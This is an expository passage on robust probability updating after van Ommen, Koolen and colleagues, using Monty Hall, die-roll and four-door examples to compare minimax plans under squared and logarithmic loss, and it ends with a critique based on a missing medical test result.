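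In *Robust Probability Updating* (2016), van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues look for the contestant's best plan for using what the host reveals without assuming how he chose it. They imagine a game in which the host picks his process to make her expected error as large as possible, and she picks the plan that keeps this maximum lowest. The next table shows the sum of the squared errors for the three doors when she has chosen door 1.

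| Her probability for door 1 | Error if q = 0 | Error if q = 1/2 | Error if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, whichever door he opens | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1/2, whichever door he opens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 if he opens door 2, 1/2 if he opens door 3 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The plan in the bottom row is the best one if the host always prefers door 3, but a poor one if he prefers door 2. The plan in the top row has an error of 0.44 against every host, and no other plan guarantees a lower error. She should therefore give her own door 1/3 and the other closed door 2/3, as she would if she knew that he tossed a coin.

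Van Ommen and colleagues give a general rule for logarithmic loss, which penalizes the agent by −log of the probability she gave to the truth. In the simplest cases, a world should have the same probability after every message that is true in it. They call this *reverse CAR*, since CAR requires a message to have the same probability in every world where it is true. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and truthfully says either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6". Naive conditioning on the first statement gives each number 1/4. The robust answer is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. After the second statement, 3 and 4 would also get 1/6 each.

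The best plan can depend on how the agent measures error. Suppose a car is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, and the host truthfully says either "door 1 or 2" or "door 2, 3 or 4". With logarithmic loss, the agent should give door 2 probability 1/4 after either statement. With squared error, she should give it about 0.32 after "door 1 or 2" and 0.21 after "door 2, 3 or 4". Van Ommen and colleagues prove that the best plan does not depend on the error measure for some sets of messages, including those in which every message leaves exactly two possibilities, as in Monty Hall. They also show that someone who bets repeatedly and reinvests her winnings should use the answer for logarithmic loss, whatever the odds.

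Van Ommen and colleagues accept that few informants try to be as unhelpful as possible. They defend the method on the grounds that its guarantee holds for any selection process, and point out that in simple cases the method agrees with a prior that a Bayesian might well have chosen anyway.

However, the guarantee applies to the agent's average error over everything she might observe. For the patient with the missing test result, the worst process is one that hides every result, since a doctor who sees a result makes no error. The robust answer is therefore to leave the probability that he is healthy at 0.99. If results go missing only when they are positive, the doctor's average error is still small, because only 1% of patients are ill. But she will wrongly tell every patient with a missing result that he is almost certainly healthy.
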